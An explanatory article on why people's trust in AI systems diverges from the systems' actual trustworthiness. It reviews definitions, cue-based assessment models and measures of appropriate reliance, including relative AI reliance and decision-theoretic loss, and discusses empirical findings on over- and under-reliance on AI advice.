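# Why people's trust in AI systems differs from how trustworthy the systems are

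## What separates trust from trustworthiness

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does, while trustworthiness concerns how the system would actually behave. The two often differ, as when people follow AI systems that are wrong or overrule ones that are right. Research on this mismatch began with studies in the 1980s and 1990s of how much people trusted automated machinery, and it now spans psychology, philosophy, computer science and law.

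People who overestimate an AI system stop checking it, and people who underestimate it throw away good output. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *AI and Ethics*, a book chapter from the Australian research organisation CSIRO Data61, that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued nearly a hundred sets of principles for ethical AI by 2021. They argue that work on such principles fails to distinguish making a system deserve trust from helping people judge it correctly, and that the second task needs its own methods.

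People can differ enormously in how much they trust the same system. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues, in *Trustworthy enough?*, interviewed 65 people about a virtual doctor, a medical agent built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Some trusted it completely, some didn't trust it at all, and many would trust it only under certain conditions. Whether the people with complete trust or those with none must have misjudged the software depends on what "trustworthy" means, and researchers disagree about that.

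### The basic terms

A *truster* is a person or organization deciding whether to trust an AI system. Trusters include users, regulators, developers and people affected by the system's decisions. The system's *actual trustworthiness* is how well it would meet the standards that matter for a given task, and its *perceived trustworthiness* is the truster's estimate of this. *Trust* is the willingness to be vulnerable to the system based on that estimate, and *reliance* is acting on the system's output.

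The idea of vulnerability comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations, which much of the AI literature has adopted. The model makes risk a precondition of trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan officer who takes such a risk by using an AI credit score, since the officer stands to lose if the applicant defaults. The paper adds that the question of trust does not arise for someone who already knows the answer and does not need the machine.

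People can rely on a system without trusting it. A nurse short of time may accept a system's reading without believing it, or because everyone else on the ward does. Someone who does trust a system may still do the job by hand because a mistake would be too serious. So whether people use a system's output is weak evidence of whether they trust it. *Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness.

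Not everyone distinguishes "trust" from "trustworthiness". In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that some writers use "trustworthiness" to mean an objective attribute of the system, while others mean someone's perception of it. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) cite a survey of explainable AI that defines trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended, which they remark is a good description of trust.

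Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for machines at all. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes an account in which a person *relies* on someone by predicting what they will do and *trusts* them by judging what they ought to do. It also notes that an AI system, unlike a clinician, has no goodwill towards the patient. Mitja Kara, writing for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, similarly argues that a machine can fail people but cannot betray them. The definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable avoids this argument because it requires only that the truster accept a risk based on what they expect the system to do. It leaves open whether anyone has let them down when the system fails.

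### Trust as a probability

A truster's judgement can be compared with the truth only if both are on the same scale. Zhu and colleagues took a definition that puts them on the same scale from the political scientist Paul Bauer. They cite a 2019 text, but the idea already appears in an earlier version, Bauer (2014), *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*.

In Bauer's scheme, every case of trust has three elements: a truster A, a trustee B, and a behaviour X that A would prefer B to show. Suppose Peter (A) is thinking of lending John (B) 20 euros, and X is John's repaying it. John's trustworthiness, P_B, is the objective probability that he will repay the money. Peter's trust, P_A, is his subjective estimate of P_B, and it may be wrong. Both probabilities may change if any of the three elements changes. For example, John may be much less likely to repay 50,000 euros.

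For Zhu and colleagues, B is an AI system, and X may be an ordinary function, such as predicting a crop yield, respect for an ethical constraint, such as privacy, or what they call a meta-level behaviour, such as explaining a decision. The truster makes her estimate before the system acts, and the system may change in the meantime. The same estimate can be right in January and wrong in June, after an update.

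The gap is then P_A − P_B. If a system does what a truster wants in 70 per cent of cases (P_B = 0.7) and she estimates 90 per cent (P_A = 0.9), the gap is +0.2. Bauer defines risk as one minus each probability, so the truster expects failure in 10 per cent of uses, while the actual rate is 30 per cent.

People also differ in how certain they are of their estimates. Bauer represents this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. A truster might say 66 per cent but allow for anything between 50 and 83, while someone who knows nothing about the trustee has a range that covers most of the scale. If two people give the same estimate, the one with the wider range may be much easier to persuade.

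Critics have objected that a person who puts the probability at 1 sees no risk, even though risk was supposed to be essential to trust. Bauer replies that the objective risk remains, whatever the truster believes. Another objection is that people do not calculate probabilities this way. The definition does not require them to, since an estimate can be hasty, emotional or biased.

Bauer also insists that trust is an expectation, not an act. Someone may lend the money because P_A is high, but also because they are coerced, are indifferent or have no other option. His "trust" therefore corresponds to perceived trustworthiness, not to the willingness that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman meant. Zhu and colleagues adopt Bauer's usage, so their gap between trust and trustworthiness is the gap between an estimate of trustworthiness and its true value.

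In ordinary speech, people either trust a thing or don't. Zhu and colleagues note that people who accept a system also accept the harm that comes if it fails. The chapter reconciles this yes-or-no trust with probabilities by using a threshold on the scale, above which the truster counts the system as trusted. Zhu and colleagues do not propose a value for the threshold.

Converting an estimate to a yes or no with a threshold loses most of the information in it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the system's true value is 0.75. Estimates of 0.72 and 0.99 both become "yes", though only 0.72 is close to the true value. An estimate of 0.68 becomes "no", though it is far more accurate than 0.99. Measuring how well people judge a system therefore requires more than a yes-or-no answer from them.

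Why would P_A and P_B differ at all? Zhu and colleagues name four possible sources of the gap:

- the truster's numeracy, which affects how well they understand evidence of trustworthiness;
- the truster's prior beliefs and experiences;
- what the truster prefers and expects by way of behaviour, evidence and explanation;
- the part of the system's behaviour that the truster can observe.

They write that the reasons for the gap "may be related to" these four issues, but they did not test this. The chapter has no experiment that varies any of the four and no estimate of how much each contributes. Its only case is a retrospective look at a farming project. The list also doesn't explain how an issue such as poor numeracy leads to a wrong estimate of trustworthiness, which would require an account of how trusters form estimates.

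### How a truster arrives at an estimate

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) present the trustworthiness assessment model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* They adapted it from the psychology of how people judge each other, chiefly Brunswik's lens model and Funder's realistic accuracy model of 1995. For example, an observer can't see extraversion directly, but infers it from signs such as talking a lot and wearing colourful clothes. Whether the inference is right depends on the person, the signs available and the observer.

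Trustworthiness is hidden in the same way. Testers can only estimate even a system's accuracy, using whatever cases they have. People therefore have to infer trustworthiness from *cues*, meaning any observable signs of it. Cues include an accuracy figure in a manual, a wrong answer, an explanation, a slow response, a company logo, or a colleague's remark.

The truster starts with standards, which Schlicker and colleagues picture as a checklist of requirements such as "more accurate than I am" and "keeps my data private". Someone with perfect knowledge of the system could tick or cross every box, and the completed list would be the system's actual trustworthiness for this truster. The truster has only cues, so they tick some boxes, cross others and leave the rest blank, and the resulting list is the system's perceived trustworthiness. How closely the two lists agree depends on four conditions.

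The cues must be *relevant*, meaning that they correlate with actual trustworthiness. Performance on the task is a relevant cue, and the brand's popularity is a weak one. A humanlike manner tends to raise trust, but it may carry no information about what the system can do, because a developer can give it to any system, good or bad.

Relevant cues must also be *available*. Knowing the quality of the training data would help people judge many systems, but users mostly have no access to that information. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 participants made-up smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness and some without. Participants rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a middling label, so they seem to have assumed that a product without a label was about average.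 That assumption would be far off for a very good or very bad product, although the experiment couldn't measure the error because the products weren't real.

Next, the truster has to *detect* the cue. A developer may publish a full description of the training data behind a link that hardly anyone sees. Time pressure, mood and limited attention all make cues easier to miss. The truster's own standards also affect which cues they look for. Someone who cares about privacy, for example, may read the terms of service instead of just clicking "accept".

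Last, the truster has to *weigh* the cue properly (Schlicker and colleagues say "utilise"). They cite the most evidence of error for this step. Lay people appear to give a few of their own experiences with a system more weight than the results of large-scale tests. They also appear to hold early errors against a system more than later ones.

People can notice a cue without giving it weight when they decide how far to trust a system. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more multifunctional. No other effect of the two manipulations on the six outcomes remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants therefore noticed the cue, but it did not reliably change how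 far they trusted the assistant. They may have been right not to give it more weight, since the number of things a program can do is weak evidence of how well it does them.

People can also weigh a cue differently depending on whose work they think they are judging. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed people who review software changes about which cues shaped their initial trust in a change, once for human authors and once for AI. Eighty-two respondents chose the author's familiarity with that part of the program only for human authors, and 19 chose it only for AI. Reviewers also started with less trust in the AI's work and used a narrower set of cues to judge it. These are self-reports, so they may not match what influences reviewers in practice.

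All four conditions have to hold. A truster with excellent judgement can't assess a system from irrelevant cues alone, and a perfect set of test results doesn't help someone who misreads it.

An assessment can therefore be *justified* without being *accurate*. A user might find every available cue and weigh each one properly, but the system does badly in one kind of situation and none of the cues reveal it. Her estimate will be wrong even though she made no mistake. The remedy is to publish the missing cue, since training her would not help. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing such people of lacking calibrated trust. They add that the term "calibrated trust" is ambiguous. Researchers have used it for an estimate that matches the system, for a level of trust that matches some property such as accuracy, and for a habit of accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

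The model then moves from the estimate to the decision using two thresholds, where Zhu and colleagues use one. If a large enough share of the boxes on the list is ticked, the truster becomes willing to be vulnerable. People with a general propensity to trust need fewer ticks. Whether the truster then relies on the system depends on a second threshold, which rises with the risks of the situation and falls with the benefits. This explains how someone can sincerely trust a system and still not use it.

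Schlicker and colleagues collected no data for their conceptual paper. They don't specify how trusters combine cues into an overall estimate, though they suggest it is more complicated than adding them up. They also concede that people may be unable to state their standards or report which cues they used, which makes parts of the model hard to test. The virtual-doctor interviews and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on software that manages investments, both apply the model. So far, it is better regarded as a description of where judgements can go wrong than as a theory that has passed a test.

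### Where the four sources fit

The model by Schlicker and colleagues gives the list from 2021 some structure. They did not build the model around that list, so the matching below is an interpretation.

| Source of the gap | Place in the model | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | Weighing of cues | The truster finds the right accuracy figure and misreads it |
| Prior beliefs and experience | Detection and weighing of cues | The truster discounts a good test record because of one remembered failure |
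| Preferences and expectations | The truster's standards, and through them the search for cues | The truster checks how the system handles data and never asks how accurate it is |
| Observable behaviour | Relevance and availability of cues | The system fails only in cases that the truster has not met |

Three of the rows overlap somewhat. A truster who learns more about statistics may change her standards as well as her reading of the evidence. Schlicker and colleagues describe someone who first wants a system to be "accurate" and later wants it to have high specificity, meaning few false alarms. Past experience can also change a truster's standards, for instance when she gets better at the task herself and starts to expect more of the system.

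More importantly, preferences and expectations, unlike the other sources, directly affect a system's actual trustworthiness, which Schlicker and colleagues define relative to the truster's own standards. On their account, numeracy, experience and observed behaviour change actual trustworthiness only if they lead the truster to revise those standards; otherwise they affect only her estimate of it. Two people who want different things from a system may therefore reach different verdicts without either being wrong.

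### Trustworthy by whose standards?

Zhu and colleagues describe trustworthiness as "inherent" to a system. They locate it in the code, algorithms, data and design, or indirectly in the development process. On this view, trust in a system varies from one person to another, but its trustworthiness doesn't depend on who is judging it. A more recent paper, *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), likewise treats trustworthiness as a property of the system that justifies relying on it.

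Schlicker and colleagues distinguish a system's characteristics from its actual trustworthiness. The characteristics, such as accuracy on a particular data set, are the same for everyone. Actual trustworthiness is how well those characteristics match the standards of the person trusting the system, for a particular task at a particular time.

A diagnostic system might have two users who both want it to do better than they would alone. An accuracy of 85 per cent may be enough for a novice, while an expert might need 95 per cent to find the system useful. A system that is 85 per cent accurate is then trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert, and both can know this.

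The other example is a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, that is 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent accurate on dark skin. If a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient both require 90 per cent accuracy, the classifier meets that standard only for the light-skinned patient.

The system performs equally well for the novice and the expert, who hold it to different standards, whereas the two patients both ask for 90 per cent accuracy and the system performs differently for each. A defender of inherent trustworthiness could reply that classifying light skin and classifying dark skin are two tasks, and that being good at only one of them is a fact about the system. That is fair, but it only helps the patients if someone reports the accuracy for each task separately. If nine in ten of the test images showed light skin, the overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 ×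 80 = 93.5 per cent. That figure is above what both patients asked for, but it would badly mislead the patient with dark skin, for whom the system is only 80 per cent accurate.

The case of the novice and the expert is harder to dismiss, because no fact about the system alone settles whether 85 per cent is good enough. Bauer's definition, which Zhu and colleagues adopted, supports this. P_B is the probability of behaviour *that the truster prefers*, and Bauer allows it to depend on the truster, the trustee and the behaviour. Trusters with different preferences are therefore asking about different probabilities, and the word "inherent" is too strong for the chapter's own definition.

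The relative view defines trustworthiness as a match with people's standards, which has the odd consequence that people can make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it. Schlicker and colleagues accept this, and think lower standards may be sensible for people who expect near-perfection from machines. But a vendor might abuse the idea. The view also makes it harder to judge a system on behalf of the public, because the system has a separate actual trustworthiness for each person who trusts it.

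Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, treat trustworthiness as a property of the system that depends on the user's requirements and the scenario. A system is trustworthy in a scenario if it satisfies the requirements there, and trustworthy overall if it does so in every scenario it was designed for. They regard trustworthiness in this sense as objective, and as something that can hold for a whole group or society. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the capability to keep predefined commitments, or "contracts", on matters such as predictive performance and fairness. The system's designers typically write these contracts.

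The positions are closer than the word "inherent" suggests, because each needs some standard. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* says a correct system may still be untrustworthy if it is "prohibitively slow", and somebody has to decide how slow is too slow. The disagreement is over who sets the standard: the individual truster, a group of users, or the designers. This question is partly political. Mehrotra and colleagues' review found that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it.

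Even if trustworthiness is relative to a truster, a task and a standard, whether a system meets that standard doesn't depend on what the truster believes. A dark-skinned patient who thinks the classifier is 95 per cent accurate for her is wrong. Perceived trustworthiness can therefore still differ from actual trustworthiness, but anyone measuring the gap has to say whose standard they are using.

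The two people who disagreed about the virtual doctor may therefore both be right, because one may want quick advice on a cold and the other a diagnosis that she can stake her health on. But if they want the same thing, at least one of them has misread the cues. Their verdicts alone don't show which explanation is correct. The interviews suggest some of each. Schlicker and colleagues traced the spread of opinion partly to differences in standards and benchmarks, and partly to naïve theories and differences in how people found and used cues.

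### Warranted trust

A person can also judge a system's trustworthiness correctly for a bad reason. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe a user who trusts a model to make correct predictions because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and good models tend to occur together, since a project with a large budget can pay for both, but the interface does not improve the predictions. If the model is good, the user's trust matches its quality by luck.

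"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" calls trust *warranted* when trustworthiness causes it. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract, so a person's trust in it is warranted if changing that capability would change the trust. In principle, one can test this by measuring the trust, making the model better or worse at keeping the contract, and measuring the trust again. If the trust doesn't change, something other than the model's trustworthiness caused it.

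Distrust, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted, and Jacovi, Miller and colleagues think that developers should want users to have warranted distrust of a model that cannot meet its contract. A user who knows where a model fails can still use it elsewhere. Their example is a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task. If its errors follow a pattern, so that it does well on one group of loan applicants and badly on another, a user who learns the pattern has good grounds for trusting it on the first group and distrusting it on the second, even though its average score is unchanged.

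Whether trust is warranted is a separate question from whether it is accurate, and measuring trust once can't settle it. The difference shows when the system changes. If an update makes the model's predictions worse, a user whose trust comes from its performance will eventually lose some of that trust, while a user who was going by the interface will trust it as much as before.

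## How the gap is measured

Checking whether people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness requires measuring both, and a questionnaire measures only the trust. Participants typically rate statements about the AI on a scale from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask what a 5 on such a scale means, how it differs from a 6, and whether the step from 4 to 5 is as big as the step from 5 to 6. They knew of no model of trust, tested in user studies, that could answer these questions.

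A trust rating of 5 might be too high for a system that fails half the time and too low for one that almost never fails. Asking people for a probability instead, as in Bauer's scheme, partly solves this problem, because researchers can compare it with how often the system is right. But a person's estimate covers all the cases together, so it doesn't show whether they would notice the ones the system gets wrong.

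Trust ratings can also miss changes in behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Average trust ratings were nearly the same in both groups, 4.40 with highlights and 4.45 without. But when the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, people who saw highlights switched to the AI's answer 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 29.6 per cent for those who didn't.

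It is hard to say whether those ratings were too high. The software was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, no better than chance. A rating just above the middle of the scale looks too high given the software's accuracy on those reviews, but perhaps too low given its overall accuracy.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, someone may rate a system highly just because it agrees with them.

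### How far advice moves people

Researchers also watch what people do. The crudest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and take the AI's.

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. *Weight on advice* measures how far they go:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

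Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds. After seeing an algorithm's estimate of 163 pounds, the person changes the guess to 150. The weight on advice is (150 − 140) ÷ (163 − 140) = 10/23, or 0.43. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means averaging the two estimates, and 1 means adopting the advice completely. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the first guess.

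Weight on advice is useful for comparing advisers, and experiments on algorithm appreciation use it to compare algorithms with people. But whether a weight of 0.43 is good or bad depends on the correct answer. If the man weighs 165 pounds, the person should have moved further toward the advice, but if he weighs 142, moving toward it increased the person's error from 2 pounds to 8. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats weight on advice and the switch fraction as descriptions of reliance, and treats measuring *appropriate* reliance as a harder task.

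### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for that harder task. Both require the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer in each case.

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the AI was right and the person was at first wrong.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person holds firm, out of those where the AI was wrong and the person was at first right.

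Suppose a person disagrees with an AI in 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 60 of them, and she switches to its answer in 42, so her relative AI reliance is 42/60 = 0.70. She is right in the other 40 and keeps her answer in 20, so her relative self-reliance is 20/40 = 0.50. She under-relies on the AI in the 18 cases where she rejects its correct answer, and over-relies on it in the 20 where she accepts its wrong one.

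The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If both say "fake" and the final answer is "fake", the person may have followed the AI, ignored it or never looked at it, and the record would be the same. Including such cases can badly distort the result. Suppose the same person also meets 100 easy cases that she and the AI both get right. She now ends up with the AI's correct answer in 142 of 160 cases, or 89 per cent, up from 70 per cent, though she is no better at recognising good advice.

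Mistakes that a person and the AI share also distort measurements of reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe an older scoring method, used in ten of their 22 studies, that ignores the person's first answer. It counts someone as over-relying on the AI if she was wrong, got wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though she would have made the same mistake without it.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Because these ratios exclude cases of agreement, they don't measure that effect. Twenty of the 22 studies also asked people for a first answer before showing them the AI's, which may change how they use the advice. Outside the laboratory, people often see the AI's answer before they have formed their own.

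The two ratios have spread quickly since 2023. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses them in a study of unbalanced training data, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies them to advice from large language models. The 2024 paper also combines the ratios into one score by dividing the share of right advice that people adopt by the share of wrong advice they adopt. For the person above, the score is 0.70 ÷ 0.50 = 1.4. A score of 1 would mean she switched as readily to wrong answers as to right ones.

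### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Ideally both ratios would be 1, but that is often impossible. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random, the best policy is to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often. Someone who always follows a more accurate AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, even though she used the best policy available.

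In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a related contradiction in earlier research. In several experiments where people with an AI adviser did worse than the AI alone, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance. But their worse performance also suggests under-reliance, because they would apparently have done better by following the AI more.

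Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by separating a person's *reliance level*, which is the probability that she takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own, from whether she takes it in the right cases. They compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, AI advice and first answer, and who correctly judges how likely each answer is to be right.

In the example, the person took the AI's answer in 62 of the 100 disagreements. The AI was right in 42 of these and wrong in 20. By coincidence, her final answer was also correct in 62 of the 100. Suppose the ideal decision-maker could sort the disagreements into two groups of 50, with the AI right 45 times in one group and 15 times in the other. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in the first group and keep her own answers in the second, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right.

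| Decision-maker | Times the AI's answer is taken | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI (the baseline) | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal (the benchmark) | 50 | 80 |
| Ideal, but made to take the AI's answer 62 times | 62 | 75.2 |
| The person | 62 | 62 |

The third row is the clever part of the method. This decision-maker has the person's reliance level but perfect judgement about where to use it. She follows the AI in all 50 cases of the first group and in 12 of the second, which on average gives 45 + 3.6 + 26.6 = 75.2 correct answers. The distance from 80 to 75.2 is what the person loses by following the AI too often, and the distance from 75.2 to 62 is what she loses by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that anyone could gain over the baseline, here 80 − 60 = 20:

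- reliance loss = (80 − 75.2) ÷ 20 = 0.24
- discrimination loss = (75.2 − 62) ÷ 20 = 0.66

The remaining 0.10 is the part of the possible gain she achieved. Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss. She mainly needs help distinguishing the two groups.

The method also weights mistakes by how much they matter. Choosing the wrong adviser matters little when the two are about equally likely to be right, but a plain count of errors treats every mistake the same.

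Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from poor discrimination. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who gave a first answer before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the advice immediately. So studies that ask for a first answer may well understate how badly people set their overall level of reliance when they aren't asked for one.

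It is hard to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do when every case is a different text, because the data can't show how often the AI is right on similar texts. Guo and colleagues' main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker knows how each case will turn out, which sets the benchmark too high and makes people's losses look larger. Their conclusions held under a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together. The framework also covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply to the person who moved from 140 to 150 pounds.

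### The size and direction of the gap

The broadest recent evidence suggests that people rely on AI too little rather than too much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and re-arrest. When the AI disagreed with a person, people adopted its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

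These figures give a relative AI reliance of 0.34 and a relative self-reliance of 0.80. Right advice contradicted the person in about 21 per cent of all cases, and wrong advice did so in about 13 per cent. In every 100 cases, people therefore rejected right advice about 14 times and switched to a wrong answer about 3 times. By these averages, they would have been right more often if they had sided with the AI in every disagreement.

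Much of this seems to come from people's attachment to their first answer. Berger and colleagues simulated having a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, settle each disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right, about twice the rate of people who had to abandon their own answer. The second person was also worse at rejecting wrong advice (47 per cent), but the AI was right often enough that overall accuracy rose by about 4.5 percentage points.

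People who rely too little on an AI in this way may be overestimating themselves rather than underestimating the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), an experiment on logical reasoning with 249 participants, found that people who overrated their own performance relied less on the AI. Reliance depends on how people judge both themselves and the AI, so measuring it isn't enough to determine the gap between the AI's perceived and actual trustworthiness.

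Whether people appear to rely on an AI too much or too little can also depend on the denominator. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75 per cent of trials. People overrode its advice on 30.5 per cent of all trials: right advice on 20.8 per cent and wrong advice on 9.7 per cent. About two thirds of their overrides were therefore mistakes, which looks like under-reliance. But they rejected only about 28 per cent of the right advice (20.8 ÷ 75) and accepted about 61 per cent of the wrong advice (15.3 ÷ 25), which looks like over-reliance.

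*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which reports very small gaps, needs the same care. In its trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from the AIs, and that the AIs misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right.

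| Cases counted | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 998 | 3.9% missed |
| – team unsure of it | 820 | 1.1% missed |
| – team confident in it | 178 | 16.9% missed |
| First answer right | 666 | 1.7% misled |
| – at least one AI agreed with it | 604 | 0.5% misled |
| – neither AI agreed with it | 62 | 12.9% misled |

Both headline rates are low largely because most of the cases were easy. Teams that were unsure of an answer had little reason to keep it, and teams that were right usually had an AI that agreed with them. But teams missed about one correction in six when they were confident and wrong, and they gave up a right answer about one time in eight when neither AI agreed with it, although that is only eight cases.

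The denominators also add up to 1,664, although the paper reports 1,440 decisions. The denominator for missed opportunities, 998, seems too large, because a team can miss an opportunity only if an AI has the right answer. By the paper's figures, the team or an AI had the right answer in 81.2 per cent of cases and the team had it at first in 42.8 per cent, so the AIs could have helped in about 38 per cent, or some 550 of the 1,440. The definition also counts right answers that appeared only in an AI's explanation, which may add some more, but 998 looks more like the number of all wrong first answers. Elsewhere the paper states that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4 per cent of the time, which would make the missed share 5.6 per cent.

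About half of the missed corrections came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of these cases. An AI's agreement can evidently influence people, even though that influence can't be detected from a single case.

Gor and colleagues also studied delegation, where people decide whether to let an AI act before seeing its answer. In the tournament's buzzer rounds, an AI could answer on the team's behalf, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could mute an AI they distrusted. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But compared with a policy that had perfect foresight, 73 per cent of mutings came too late and 18 per cent too early. In rounds of twenty questions, the early mutings came almost ten questions too soon on average. The same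 players could therefore leave a poor AI on for too long in one game and mute a useful one too soon in another.

These results don't establish one typical gap. The trivia players often knew that they didn't know the answer, whereas many people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were choosing between two options and had already committed to one. The AIs also differed, and the trivia agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. The studies more consistently show that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues found this along with too little reliance on AI, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that changes to the interface altered how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at judging when it was right.

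### Decisions without a known right answer

Every measure of appropriate reliance requires knowing whether the AI was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that this can't be known for many real decisions. They borrow decision theory's distinction between *small-world* problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and *large-world* problems, where some of these are unknown or unknowable.

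In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. By the usual measures, her reliance was appropriate because she trusted the tool to find the shorter path and it did, but we learn very little from them about whether she made a good decision.

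Benk and Sokol argue that calibration rests on three assumptions that fail here. The first is that there is a known right answer. The length of a path is known, but nobody can say in advance which path will avoid an injury. The second is that the standard is stable, but people often work out what they want while deciding, and an AI may change their goals along the way. The third is that the options are fixed, but the hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Following the AI is only one strategy for coping with uncertainty, and measuring trust in the AI doesn't show whether following it was sensible. Benk and Sokol think experimenters often meet these assumptions by simplifying a messy problem.

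Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are hard to apply to personal and moral advice because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes, such questions may have no single correct answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether to give up a job to care for a parent, no one can establish whether the advice was correct, so the case can't be counted in the denominator of either measure.

Benk and Sokol discuss the reply that calibration only needs a better formalisation, like that of Guo and colleagues, whose framework scores decisions by payoff. A researcher could then add the risk of injury to the hiker's payoffs. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework assumes known payoffs and an optimal benchmark, so it works only once the problem is settled.

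The reply works when the outcome eventually shows who was right, as with diagnosing a skin lesion or answering a trivia question. It also works in some less clear-cut cases, if someone thinks of the missing consideration in time. It fails when nobody has listed the best option or when the person's goals change during the conversation, because the ideal decision-maker then has nothing definite to maximise. Re-arrest is an intermediate case. Courts can record whether a defendant was re-arrested, so researchers can measure how well people use a prediction of it, but a judge deciding on release has more to consider than that prediction.

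Benk and Sokol still accept that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems, and many large decisions contain some of these. The hiker, for example, needs to know whether the tool measures distances correctly, whatever else she ought to consider. As an alternative, they propose judging a decision by its process, meaning how well it reflected the person's goals and whether the strategy suited the situation. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful, and they offer no measure to replace the existing ones. For moral advice, researchers can still use measures that need no right answer, such as the switch fraction, to find out how often an AI changes people's minds, but they can't use them to determine how often it should.

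## Numeracy and the reading of risk evidence

If an AI system's task has a known right answer, its developers can publish how often the system gets it right. This accuracy rate is highly relevant to whether the system deserves trust, but it helps only people who can work out what it implies. Zhu and colleagues name poor numeracy as the first of four sources of the gap between trust and trustworthiness.

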